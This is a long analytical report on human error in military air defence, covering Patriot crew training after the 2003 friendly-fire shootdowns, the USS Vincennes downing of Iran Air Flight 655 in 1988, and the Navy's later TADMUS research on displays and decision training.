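In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how the air defence branch had reached a point where such losses were almost inevitable. Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn reading the boards' documents, interviewing specialists and watching crews train. The study became known as the Patriot Vigilance project, and Hawley reported its findings in his 2007 review.

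The team traced the losses to decisions made years earlier. Designers had automated what they could and left the remaining tasks to the operators, without working out what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Developers looked for technical fixes for the misclassifications seen in pre-war tests, but the crews, who had learned to trust the system, never received a warning about them.

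Rote drills made this worse, and commanders assessed units on the same drills, so a crew could look ready for combat without having had to think about an ambiguous track. The Army also tended to assign inexperienced people to key posts in the battery and battalion headquarters, and after 1991 it had reduced crews' training and experience levels. Its own board objected to putting a system this lethal in the hands of people "trained to such a limited standard".

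This convincingly explains why a crew would accept a false label, but it explains less well why these crews fired and others did not, since Alpha Battery belonged to the same branch and held its fire. Hawley acknowledges that specialists in his field can predict the kinds of error people will make much better than when or how often they will make them. Two shootdowns are also too few to show how much each cause contributed, so these cases alone cannot rule out that the training mattered less than the radar interference.

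The project recommended that the Army rethink the automation, the operators' roles and the chain of command so that soldiers made the firing decisions in practice as well as on paper. It also recommended developing more expert crews and command teams. The Defense Science Board independently reached similar conclusions. In extracts from its classified report that Hawley quotes, the board called for training in confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Such surprises make crews practise working out whether a symbol is a missile, a mislabelled jet or interference, whereas crews that know a missile drill is coming mostly practise speed.

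### The test of the new software

The Army's first repairs were technical. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radios that connected battalion centres to higher headquarters, and software that better classified objects and matched reports from different sensors. Soldiers then ran the system in an operational test of a larger software package, Post-Deployment Build 6.

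The test also included a fire coordination centre, a new team in the battalion command post that would take over firing decisions, somewhat like the combat information centre on the Navy's Aegis ships. The Army had begun to accept that two people in a battery's van could not manage engagements alone. A larger team can compare more sources of information but needs time to talk, so the new team had to show that it could make more accurate decisions and still make them fast enough.

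Hawley's team watched the test unit prepare from autumn 2005 to summer 2006. The unit completed its training events, but individuals and crews did not meet their performance goals. Standards were too low, feedback was poor, and too little of the training covered air battles, the subject of the test. During the test, friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were "all-too-frequent". Crews also faced the conditions that lead to such errors, including lost network connections, dropped tracks and tracks the system had matched incorrectly. Hawley gives no count, so his review does not show whether the rate had fallen.

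The poor training also weakened the test. When an undertrained crew fires on a friendly aircraft, testers can't tell how far the software, the new centre or the crew is responsible. Test staff also rewrote many events to make up for the soldiers' weaknesses, which would tend to remove the difficult cases the test most needed. The results are therefore little evidence of whether a fire coordination centre works, but they do show that even a unit preparing for a scheduled test, under observation, was poorly trained. The Army's evaluators concluded that the new software demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard provided.

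The request to release the software mostly ignored these problems, partly for administrative reasons. When a test exposes a hardware or software fault, the programme manager must produce a plan to fix it, and an independent evaluator monitors the plan. Other commands are responsible for training faults, and the evaluator judged that it had no authority to require anything from them. So an operator problem could appear in one test after another without anyone being required to fix it.

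### What changed in the training

The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its crew training and told trainees that the system could be wrong. It also showed them how to query the system for information that might confirm or contradict a classification. Looking up a track's speed is a good defence against a mislabelled jet, but a weaker one against a false track.

Hawley wanted a more thorough reform based on deliberate practice, in which trainees work repeatedly on cases slightly beyond their ability and an expert corrects them. His team and the Air Defense School built a demonstration with stand-alone simulators, new lessons and experienced soldiers as instructors. The trainees came from 5-52 Air Defense Artillery, the battalion involved in White's death. The demonstration went well, and Patriot units gained access to the simulators. But there was little follow-up on the teaching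 method, which Hawley considered the most important part. By 2011 J. Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's head of operational testing, was reporting from a newer Patriot test that the system again required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

Hawley concluded in 2017 that the same kinds of error still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when operators faced situations they had not trained for. Most of the changes to training had been additions to old courses, which had not become much longer. Soldiers still left air-battle jobs before they became really proficient. Hawley was judging a programme that had declined much of his advice, and he again gave no error rates, but Gilmore's finding supports his conclusion. Crews most likely learned to recognise the accidents of 2003 without becoming much better at recognising new ones.

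### The successor system in 2025 and 2026

The Army is moving Patriot to the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), which combines data from many sensors into one picture and can assign a target to any suitable weapon on the network. According to the U.S. Army's *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires*, the system is already in the field and developers have tried to bring in soldiers' feedback earlier.

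A battery on such a network should be much less isolated than the ones in Iraq. It may also be better protected against several sensors making the same mistake, depending on how different the sensors are. A Patriot radar and an airborne radar are unlikely to suffer the same interference, so their agreement is good evidence that a track is real. If several similar radars produce the same false track, combining their reports into one symbol could make operators more confident and hide disagreement or duplication among the reports. Operators would need to see which sensors support a track and which ones should have detected it but did not.

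On 2 October 2025, soldiers from another Patriot battalion used IBCS in a flight test against two manoeuvring cruise missiles, according to *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System*, a report from DVIDS, the US military's media service. The test completed a follow-on round of operational testing. Hitting two cruise missiles is an achievement, but it takes a different skill from holding fire on a friendly jet that the system has labelled a missile.

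Most of the evidence on that skill is secret. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, assessed whether soldiers could operate IBCS and whether their training was adequate, and put the details in a classified report in March 2023. It did not change its assessment after the 2024 fiscal year, and again told the Army to finish correcting the deficiencies and demonstrate the corrections. DOT&E reported that in an earlier test, workstations lagged and froze during missions and took a median of about 13 minutes to repair, which was a more basic obstacle to checking anything.

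Training has changed more slowly than equipment. In Army Times' *Army missile defense soldiers must learn more than just their weapons system* (2018), William Lamb of Northrop Grumman, the company developing IBCS, said soldiers were still learning individual weapons and predicted that IBCS would change this. The Army's clearest personnel reform since then is a new specialty for Patriot and THAAD, a system that intercepts longer-range ballistic missiles. In *Army consolidates air and missile defense roles into new MOS*, Terrill (2026) reports that the new specialty merges two Patriot specialties, covers both operation and maintenance, and was due to start on 1 October 2026 with about 300 soldiers.

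This could produce people with a deeper knowledge of how the equipment fails, which Patriot crews lacked in 2003. It could also leave them less time to train for air battles, since they must learn two systems and how to repair them. Hawley thought an operator needed several years of full-time work to become competent, so a new job title will help only if the Army keeps people in the job that long. That may be difficult now. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Needs New Strategy, Improved Command For Air Defenses* (August 2026) describes Army air defenders as facing the largest air and missile defence fight in American history.

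## USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar, computers and missiles and can track many aircraft at once. The ship's computer correctly recorded the airliner's height, speed and IFF code, but the crew gave the captain different information. This differs from the Patriot case, in which the crew that fired on the Tornado had accepted a false label from its computer.

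The main source is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. General George Crist, who commanded U.S. forces in the region, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added their own judgments as endorsements. Fogarty's team had the ship's data tapes, which recorded the radar tracks, the IFF replies and many of the operators' button presses second by second.

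### What the radar recorded and what the crew reported

Captain Will Rogers had been firing on Iranian gunboats for about four minutes when the airliner took off at 10:17 Iranian time. He had reasons to expect an aircraft to join the fight. Iranian fighters had flown from Bandar Abbas during a sea battle in the same area in April. Iran had moved at least one F-14 fighter there on 25 June, and intelligence officers had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. In 1987, an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly hit another American ship, USS Stark, and commanders had since told captains that they did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them.

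The main events of the next seven minutes were as follows, with distances in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres each).

| Time | Ship's recorded data | What the crew reported or later recalled | Captain Rogers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles away, 900 feet, civil IFF code | "Unknown, assumed enemy" | Directing the fight with the gunboats |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, 334 knots, same code | A military IFF reply; an F-14 | Learns of a possible threat |
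| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet, 350 knots | An F-14; one officer says it may be an airliner | Plans to fire at 20 miles unless it turns away |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet, 360 knots | Some operators recall a descent | Holds fire while the warnings continue |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, 371 knots | Losing height and gaining speed | Decides to fire late in this minute |
| 10:24 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet, 380 knots | Several recall about 7,800 feet; one recalls 445 knots | Turns the firing key at 5 seconds past |

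The missiles hit 38 seconds after Rogers turned the key, with the airliner 8 miles away at 13,500 feet and still climbing.

The first label was "unknown, assumed enemy", which a standing order required for every track that originated in Iran. Every airliner that left Bandar Abbas therefore started with this label, and the crew could learn nothing from it except where the aircraft had taken off. After the shootdown, Crist directed that the order be corrected.

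A sailor checked the airline timetable, which was sensible but assumed that airliners leave on time. Flight 655 was due to leave at 9:50 and left 27 minutes late, so the timetable listed nothing for 10:17. Cox (2018), the director of the US Navy's history office, adds in *The Fog of War* that the dark control room and a time-zone difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai made the mistake easier to make.

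### An IFF reply from the airfield

At 10:20 the identification supervisor announced that the aircraft had replied in Mode 2, a military IFF mode, with a code that Iranian F-14s had used. Flight 655 was an Airbus, and Airbus has never delivered an airliner that could send Mode 2. It was replying in Mode 3, which civil and military aircraft both use, with the code the control tower had given it.

The supervisor had read the reply on a separate IFF unit at his console. This unit accepts replies only from a band of distances called the range gate. The gate does not follow a selected aircraft, so the operator has to keep moving it by hand. The supervisor placed the gate over Bandar Abbas as the airliner took off and left it there for almost 90 seconds. By then the airliner had flown roughly six miles, and the unit was still collecting replies from the airfield.

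A signal from a parked aircraft would not normally carry that far over the sea, but that morning the air near the surface was bending radio waves along the water, an effect called ducting. Fogarty concluded that the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, though nobody could confirm which one. The unit's display was reliable only if the reply from inside the gate came from the aircraft the operator had selected. The interceptor that killed Lieutenant White in Iraq depended on a similar assumption about the object its seeker found.

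The crew could check the transponder reply by interrogating the aircraft again. The tactical information coordinator, who passed air reports to the command team, said he did this and got only a Mode 3 reply. The track still kept its F-14 label.

Crowe argued that this made little difference, because an attacker could send Mode 3 as a disguise or send nothing, as Iranian F-4s had done in April. He was right that a Mode 3 reply could not prove the aircraft was civilian. But the crew had called it an F-14 largely because of a Mode 2 reply, and a second query that produced no Mode 2 reply was a good reason to change the label back to "unknown".

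### Track 4474

The reports of a descent are harder to explain. In her master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, Dotterway (1992) tested an explanation that Rogers had given her in interviews.

American and allied ships in the area shared their tracks over a data link, and each track had a four-digit number. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474. A nearby frigate, USS Sides, reported the same aircraft as 4131. The Aegis computer matched the two tracks, kept 4131 and released 4474, without alerting the operators. About three minutes later, a British ship's report put 4474 back on the link as the number of an American A-6 attack jet over the Gulf of Oman.

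Rogers recalled asking "What is 4474 doing?" as the airliner neared the 20-mile point. By his account, an operator typed the number on a keypad instead of selecting the symbol on the screen, and so read out the A-6's speed and descent.

The tapes partly support him. At 10:22 one console called up track 4474 for five seconds, at a range of 110 miles, a height of 11,900 feet and a speed of 448 knots. Dotterway shows that this reading doesn't belong with the rest. In the recorded data, the correlation between range and height is −0.997 without it and only −0.293 with it. The range alone shows the mismatch, since the airliner was about 20 miles away at the time. The speeds crew members remembered are stronger evidence. They recalled 445 or 450 knots, very close to the A-6's speed, while the airliner never exceeded 385.

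Fogarty rejected the idea of a "track crossover" because no two aircraft held the same number at once. This does not address Rogers's claim that one number passed from one aircraft to another, which Fogarty's own timeline records. Other objections to Rogers's account are stronger. An operator who called up 4474 would have had its range of 110 miles on the same display as its speed. Nobody recorded the internal voice circuit, so the five-second look cannot be tied to the captain's question. Track 4474 also dropped out of the system 40 seconds later, but the reports of a descent continued until the ship fired its missiles.

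Cox presents the mix-up as established fact, which goes further than the evidence supports. The mix-up may well have started the reports of a descent, but something else must have kept them going.

### A height with no direction

Four large screens in the control room displayed each track's position, course and label, but could not display its height in real time. To get the height, an operator had to select the track and read a number on a small text display at the console. The number did not indicate whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. To find out, the operator had to take a second reading some seconds later and compare it with the first from memory, while the ship was turning hard at 30 knots and books were falling off the desks.

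Fogarty thought that the crew might have confused altitude with range. The tactical information coordinator was calling out updates as the aircraft came closer. If he gave only the range, listeners could have taken it for altitude, or he could have read out the wrong figure himself. The numbers fit this explanation. At 12 miles the airliner was a little above 12,000 feet, so "twelve" would have been right for both. After that, the range kept falling while the altitude rose. According to Crist, the coordinator reported a loss of 1,000 feet per mile, which is what a listener would infer from hearing miles as thousands of feet.

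This does not explain why several people remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. Fogarty traced one such memory to the half-minute after the missiles hit, when the airliner was falling through that height. The crew may have confused moments from those few frantic minutes, which is a reason to be careful with every figure that comes only from them.

Crist mainly criticized the officer who advised Rogers on air threats for passing on the reports of a descent as fact without looking at the text display in front of him. One look would have shown an altitude of about 12,000 feet, higher than any earlier reading, although it would not have shown the climb itself. Crowe wanted the Navy to look into displaying "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens.

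### A fleet-defence system beside an airfield

Fogarty found that the Navy had designed its tools for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones mainly for use on the open ocean, where long-range radar gives the crew time. Crowe made the same point in defence of Aegis, saying that the advantage of its long range could be "severely eroded" near an airfield on land because no machine can change the distance.

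The time formula for the Patriot batteries shows how much the ship lost. Rogers wanted to fire before the aircraft came much closer than 10 miles, because his defensive missiles worked less well inside that distance and Iran's Maverick missiles could reach 13 miles. The aircraft was covering about six miles a minute. Leaving out the interceptor's own flight time, a first detection at 47 miles gave the ship

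(47 − 10)/6 ≈ 6 minutes.

If the same aircraft had approached over open water and the radar had first detected it at a hypothetical 200 miles, the ship would have had about 32 minutes to send up a fighter to look, or just to watch the aircraft level off. Rogers did not get the full six minutes, because he first heard of a possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire.

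The open ocean also has fewer airliners than the Gulf, where eighteen commercial routes covered at least half of the navigable water and more than 1,000 airliners flew over every week. Ships found the high-flying ones fairly easy to recognise. Flight 655 was on a short hop with an assigned height of only 14,000 feet, so it looked less like a typical airliner. Rogers counted its low height against it, as well as its position three or four miles from the centre of its airway, although the airway was 20 miles wide.

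The crew's training had not prepared it to recognise an airliner. In an exercise off the Philippines in May, the Vincennes had to pick out 17 attacking aircraft from ordinary traffic near an air base. It told friendly aircraft from attackers mainly by their Mode 4 replies, which no airliner sends, so a crew could do very well in the exercise without learning that skill. The Navy then sent the ship to the Gulf at short notice, and the crew missed two exercises designed for ships going there. Fogarty recommended that some target drones in future missile exercises fly like airliners.

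The ship's warnings were another weak test. American warships in the Gulf had one radio for civil aviation frequencies. It was tuned to the distress channel and could take an hour to retune, so the Vincennes could not easily call air traffic control. The ship addressed its warnings to an "unidentified aircraft", giving the course and speed, and a pilot might not have realised they were meant for him. Fogarty thought the pilot of Flight 655 was probably not listening to the distress channel, because he was busy with the climb and with two control centres.

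The ship also sent warnings on the military distress frequency. The task force had briefed newly arrived ships that neither Iranians nor commercial aircraft would answer there. The crew should therefore have expected silence whether the aircraft was a fighter or an airliner.

### The captain of USS Sides

Commander David Carlson, the captain of Sides, was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and watched the same aircraft on a less capable radar. He decided it was not a threat. The U.S. Department of Defense report lists his reasons: the aircraft would not pass close to Sides, F-14s had a limited ability to attack ships, the aircraft was not emitting fighter radar signals, and earlier flights had behaved the same way. He noted its altitude as 11,000 feet and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane.

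Cox adds two more cues: the aircraft did not react when Sides locked its missile radar onto it, and it was climbing steadily. The radar lock would probably have alarmed a military pilot with a warning receiver. Cox writes that Carlson judged the aircraft to be an airliner, whereas Fogarty's timeline records only that he judged it a "non-threat".

Some of Carlson's cues could not identify the aircraft. For example, a fighter on its way to attack the Vincennes would also have passed the Sides at a distance. The aircraft's steady climb was better evidence, and the Vincennes also had that information.

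Rogers ordered much the same test when the aircraft was about 20 miles away. His air-warfare adviser, who already believed it was an F-14, thought that it then veered towards another American ship, the Montgomery. According to the tapes, it held its course to within about two degrees. The Vincennes did not assign a fire-control radar to it until after Rogers had turned the firing key, so the test had not yet taken place when the adviser thought he saw the aircraft react.

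Some sailors on Sides went further than their captain. Two recognised the flight from its Mode 3 code as the regular service that crews called the "Haj flight". They said they had told the officer in charge of the control room, who did not remember being told. Another man recalled people yelling that it was a commercial aircraft.

Carlson knew that the Vincennes's crew was calling the aircraft an F-14, but according to Cox, he kept his own view to himself because he assumed that Aegis gave them a better picture. The Vincennes did have the better radar, and its computer was sending other ships correct altitudes that showed the aircraft climbing. But Carlson had no way of knowing that people in the Vincennes's control room were calling out falling altitudes.

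It is unclear whether a warning from Carlson on the Sides would have helped. When an officer on the Vincennes jumped up and said "possible" commercial aircraft, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it, and the engagement went on. A warning from a second ship with its own radar should have carried more weight than one voice in a noisy room. But the Sides had just come under Rogers's tactical command, and Carlson would have had to contradict the captain of the best-equipped ship in the area with about two minutes left.

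### Scenario fulfilment

Puzzled by the difference between the tapes and the testimony, Fogarty asked the Navy for medical officers who had studied combat stress. They suggested that the crew had experienced "scenario fulfilment", in which people unconsciously distort information to fit a situation they already expect. On this reading, the crew expected an Iranian fighter to join the gunboats, believed they had found it after the Mode 2 reply, and then perceived the descent that an attacking fighter would make.

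The best example is the tactical information coordinator, who had no doubt that the aircraft was an F-14. He thought the officer at the air-warfare console was weak, so he took the lead. He used every gap on the voice circuit to keep the commanders' attention on the aircraft, and by the end he was shouting. Three other people supported his report that the aircraft was descending, though Crowe doubted that they had all reached that conclusion independently.

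Rogers had organised the control room in a way that made it less likely that anyone would correct the reports. He had moved his best air-warfare officer to a seat beside him, where the officer also had to handle radio reports to headquarters, and had left the air-warfare console to someone less experienced. The tapes show that the less experienced officer repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons in the last minutes, while another operator asked more than 20 times for a fire-control radar that the officer had not yet authorised. Crist thought that the change had left Rogers without a second check on the reports.

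Scenario fulfilment explains well why the repeated Mode 3 reply, the call of "possible" airliner and the numbers on the text displays changed nobody's mind. It explains less convincingly where the false height came from. Fogarty found that the heights reaching the captain were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, more than three minutes after the crew settled on an F-14. If expectation distorted what people read, the distortion started late. Rising stress could account for the delay, but a theory that can explain an error at any moment is hard to test. The medical officers also arrived after the hearings had closed.

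Dotterway argued that stress mattered less than Fogarty believed, and that the crew's main failure was confusing two aircraft. Her account also has gaps, but it doesn't assume that anyone misread a display for psychological reasons. The wrong information probably came from ordinary slips, such as the unmoved range gate, a range heard as a height and perhaps the reused track number, and went uncorrected because of what the crew expected. Fogarty recommended further study of stress in such crews, and the Navy later set up a research programme on how they make decisions.

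### Whether Aegis had identified an airliner

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) instead present the crew's behaviour as an example of algorithm aversion, which they use to introduce an experiment with West Point cadets. They write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output.

Crowe's endorsement contradicts the first part. He wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this was "still a matter for human judgment". The investigation's details support him. The ship's radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. The automatic identification rule that the report describes applied only to tracks above 55,000 feet and faster than 1,150 knots, and it labelled them as assumed enemies. Crew members entered both of the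 labels that Flight 655 carried, so they had no automatic identification of the aircraft as an airliner to reject.

Kahn and colleagues have stronger support if they claim only that the crew neglected good data. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's information alone. The air-warfare adviser told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he had found reliable. He did prefer his colleagues to the machine, but he hadn't disbelieved the display, because he hadn't looked at it.

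The crew also trusted one piece of equipment too much, the separate IFF unit that had shown a single Mode 2 reply. Trusting machines more would not have helped them decide which of the two displays to believe. To decide, they needed to know that the main system tied each IFF reply to a track, while the separate unit accepted a reply from anything inside the gate.

### Admiral Crowe's defence of the captain

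Crowe accepted that the crew had made mistakes but denied that the mistakes had decided the outcome. Without the F-14 report, he argued, the aircraft would have remained an "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it in the same way. Without the report of a descent, it would still have been low enough to attack. Rogers would still have faced an unknown aircraft that had come from a military airfield and was flying straight at a ship in battle, ignoring warnings and leaving almost no time. Crowe said Rogers had "every right to suspect" a connection with the gunboats until someone proved otherwise. Nobody did, and Crowe saw no prudent alternative to firing.

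The rules of engagement support Rogers's decision to fire. One of the orders in force included the words "we do not want, nor intend, to absorb" a first attack. A captain who follows such an order will fire on weaker evidence than one whose orders give equal weight to the lives on an unknown aircraft. Rogers also showed some restraint by waiting until the aircraft was about 10 miles away, although he had permission to fire at 20.

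Crowe described these circumstances as beyond Rogers's control, which is doubtful for the surface battle. Cox writes that Rogers had pushed for a more active role and that the Vincennes crossed into Iranian waters against standing orders while chasing the gunboats. Some other officers thought his aggressiveness had got him into the situation. Fogarty also recorded the entry into Iranian waters, but found that Rogers had applied the rules correctly because the boats had fired on his helicopter and then closed on his ships. Either way, Crowe judged the decision from the moment the airliner took off, when most of the time pressure already existed.

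Most of the remaining cues also fitted an airliner. Bandar Abbas was a civil airport as well as a military one. The aircraft was flying towards the Vincennes partly because the ship had moved to within a mile of the centre of the airway, so any flight to Dubai would have headed roughly towards it. Because these cues fitted both an airliner and a fighter, they barely changed the odds of either. Investigators counted ten civil flights scheduled from Bandar Abbas that day, some of them legs of the same service. F-14s had been flying about one patrol a day from there, and pairs of fighters had flown 25 patrols in the first half of June. On an ordinary day, an aircraft taking off was more likely to be an airliner than a fighter, although a battle nearby made a fighter more likely than usual.

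Crowe's argument that neither error was critical has a further problem, because he considered them one at a time. Evidence multiplies the odds. If *O* is the odds of a fighter before the reports, and *a* and *b* are how many times likelier each report is to come from a fighter than from an airliner, then the odds after both reports are

*O* × *a* × *b*,

provided that the reports are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds start at 1 to 3, that a Mode 2 reply multiplies them by 20, and that a descent multiplies them by 10. With both reports, the odds are about 67 to 1 in favour of a fighter. Take away the Mode 2 reply and they are still more than 3 to 1. Take away only the descent and they are nearly 7 to 1. So neither error seems to matter, just as Crowe argued. Take away both and the odds go back to 1 to 3, and the aircraft is probably an airliner. A correct report of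 a steady climb would have lowered them further.

Crist was less sure than Crowe that the errors were harmless, and wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crist's view seems more likely to be right. That does not make Rogers's decision unreasonable given what he had heard, since he received what sounded like two separate signs of an attack. If the coordinator reported a descent only because he already believed the aircraft was an F-14, the second sign was largely a repeat of the first, and Rogers had less than a minute to find that out.

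## The US Navy's research on displays and training after the Vincennes

After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the US Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). For about nine years, Navy laboratories, universities and companies studied how a warship's commanders decide whether an unidentified aircraft means to attack. The researchers also had in mind the USS Stark, which was hit by an aircraft's attack after its captain judged the aircraft harmless and did not fire. Making crews slower to shoot would not have prevented that kind of mistake.

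The researchers developed a new display and several kinds of training. Many of their results appear in *Making Decisions Under Stress*, a 1998 book edited by the psychologists Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas.

### Errors that experienced officers made

The researchers first measured how well officers did with the displays they already had. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) describes a test of six pairs of officers in a simulated Aegis control room. In each pair, one officer played the captain and the other played the tactical action officer, who directs the fighting from the control room on the captain's behalf. The pairs worked through four scenarios of about 25 minutes, each with 11 to 14 important contacts among many others.

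Raters counted errors that could cause deaths or serious political embarrassment, such as taking no defensive measure when an aircraft came within range to fire its weapons. The average count was 14 and the lowest was nine. The officers took only about half the actions the rules of engagement required.

Some of the officers' mistakes resembled those on the Vincennes. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that officers confused track 7003 with track 7033, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and attached past events to the wrong track. Some also kept their first assessment of a track throughout a scenario, whatever they learned later. These officers were short of time but in no danger, so their mistakes give some support to Dotterway's view that fear and combat stress mattered less on the Vincennes than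 Fogarty believed.

### A display that kept a track's history

The existing displays still left officers to work out climbs and descents from memory, sometimes for three or four contacts a minute.

The TADMUS prototype plotted each track from the side, with distance from the ship along one axis and height along the other. When an officer selected a track, the display replayed its past movement, so a descent appeared as a falling line. The plot also showed the areas that the aircraft's weapons and the ship's own weapons could reach. An arrow beside the height reading showed whether the aircraft was climbing, level or descending, much as Admiral Crowe had wanted.

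On the Vincennes, this plot would have shown the airliner's climb to anyone who looked. It might also have exposed a mistyped track number, because an aircraft 110 miles away would have appeared in the wrong part of the plot. It would have helped less with the Mode 2 reply, which came from a separate unit.

Another panel, called "basis for assessment", let an officer choose "threat", "non-threat" or "unknown" and see the evidence for and against that assessment, the information still missing, and the assumptions he would have to accept. For example, calling a track a threat might mean assuming that it carried a weapon, which the officer could check by sending a friendly aircraft to look.

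This panel displayed a kind of assumption check, but the published example concerns an assumption about the aircraft. The panel would show an officer that an IFF reply might belong to another aircraft, or that a threat profile suited a different sea, only if the designers had foreseen the problem.

The designers used most of the screen to help officers recognise situations quickly. Their colleagues had analysed 14 real incidents and found that officers made about 87% of their judgements about a situation by matching it to a familiar pattern. In the remaining cases, they had to construct an explanation. That division of the screen suits everyday work, but a ship is probably most likely to shoot down an airliner in an unfamiliar situation.

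### The display in front of eight command teams

Morrison and colleagues tested an earlier, similar version of the display with eight experienced command teams. Each team ran two scenarios with its usual displays and two with the prototype added, and the researchers varied the order. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions with many ambiguous tracks and little time.

At set moments, the researchers asked the teams which tracks mattered most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. Teams with the prototype picked out significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through the scenarios. The teams did not differ late in the scenarios, perhaps because the dangerous tracks were obvious to everyone by then.

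The researchers recorded how often team members had to ask about or repeat information, but did not directly test what the officers remembered. With the prototype, teams exchanged less sensor data by voice and were less likely to need clarification about a track's height, speed or signals. They still needed just as much clarification about where a track was, because the prototype was not linked to the map display.

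Teams using the prototype were also more likely to defend the ship in time against imminent threats. They issued about as many warnings and aimed fire-control radar at about as many tracks with the prototype as without it. The researchers argued that holding back from such provocative steps can be good judgement. That is fair, but it makes the lack of a difference hard to count as either a success or a failure.

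These results are more relevant to the Stark than to the Vincennes. They show crews noticing threats earlier and defending themselves more reliably, but the paper gives no count of attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft. The officers rated the panel of evidence and assumptions highly as a way to prevent such attacks, but they looked more often at the panels for quick recognition. The researchers did not have the resources to test each panel separately, so nobody knows how much the list of assumptions contributed.

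### Building a story and trying to break it

Marvin Cohen, Jared Freeman and Bryan Thompson of Cognitive Technologies, a research company in Virginia, developed the training. Their chapter in the TADMUS volume, *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (1998), drew on interviews about nine incidents in which naval officers had to decide whether to engage a contact of unknown intent. Less experienced officers concentrated on the contact's speed, height, range and heading. More experienced officers also asked why a country would attack now, why it would choose this ship and this kind of aircraft, and how the aircraft could have found its target.

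The course turned this habit into a procedure called STEP. An officer builds a story around the current assessment, tests it against the evidence, evaluates the assumptions it depends on, and plans in case it is wrong.

In one of the incidents, an aircraft flew slowly and low towards an Aegis cruiser from the direction of Iran. It did not answer IFF queries and emitted no radar signals. The ship's air-warfare officer considered whether it was attacking. Its origin, low altitude and silence were consistent with an attack, but an attacker would normally fly faster.

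The officer tried to explain the aircraft's slow speed. The pilot might be looking for the ship by eye, but then he would fly a search pattern, and this aircraft was flying straight. He might know the ship's position from observers on shore, but then he would head directly for it, and his course was slightly off. He might be searching by radar, but the ship would have detected the signals. The only explanation left was that the pilot planned to fire blind, which the officer thought possible but unlikely.

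The course teaches a technique for finding a different story. The officer imagines that an infallible crystal ball has told him his conclusion is wrong, and he has to explain the same evidence another way. If he finds an explanation, the crystal ball can reject that too, and he looks for another. In this case it would say that the aircraft was not hostile. The officer had already thought of one possible explanation, that a friendly pilot had switched off his IFF set before flying near Iran and forgotten to switch it on again.

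That explanation required one ordinary lapse, while an attack would have required a pilot willing to shoot without knowing where his target was. The officer held fire but aimed a fire-control radar at the aircraft as a warning, in case he was wrong. The aircraft immediately switched on its IFF and sent a friendly reply.

His questions were useful because they went beyond the evidence that had caused the suspicion, unlike the Patriot crew's repeated IFF query to the Tornado. He worked out what else should be true if the aircraft were attacking, then looked for it.

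A weakness of the method is that a determined officer can explain away almost anything. In another incident over the Gulf of Sidra, an officer decided that an aircraft circling in plain view was an attacker with a broken radar. His captain thought, correctly, that it was a friendly aircraft with a broken radio, making a poor attempt at the triangular course that signalled a return to the fleet. Cohen and colleagues compare such explanations to stretching a spring that eventually snaps back, but they can't say exactly when an explanation has been stretched too far. A crew convinced that Flight 655 was an F-14 could have explained its civil IFF code as a disguise, as Crowe later did.

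### When to stop checking

Officers don't always have time for stories, so the course includes a "quick test". Under this test, an officer should probably act at once unless three conditions all hold: the risk of delay is acceptable, a mistake would have serious consequences, and something about the situation is unfamiliar or doesn't fit.

The interviews suggested that experienced officers often have more time than they first appear to. Less experienced officers were ready to shoot once the ship was within the official range of the contact's weapons. Experienced officers considered the range at which this enemy had fired in the past, or watched for something the contact had to do before firing, such as changing altitude. They also prepared their own weapons so they could wait longer and still respond.

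The trade-off can be written as a formula, although the course does not use one. Let *p* be the chance that firing now would hit the wrong aircraft, and *q* the chance that one more check would reveal such a mistake in time. Let *d* be the amount by which waiting raises the chance that the ship is hit. If *L* is the harm from shooting down the wrong aircraft and *H* the harm from a hit on the ship, another check is worth making when

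*p* × *q* × *L* > *d* × *H*.

Suppose the two harms are equal, *p* is 30%, and *q*, the chance that the check exposes a mistake, is 50%. The check is then worth making if waiting adds less than 15 percentage points to the chance of a hit. If the crew only rereads the data behind the original label, *q* might be 2%, and they should accept no more than 0.6 percentage points of extra risk.

Cohen and colleagues avoid expressing uncertainty as a single probability. They argue that it doesn't show whether evidence is missing, conflicting or dependent on a doubtful assumption, and that an officer can't plan for a 70% chance that an aircraft is hostile. These are good reasons not to have officers calculate probabilities during an engagement.

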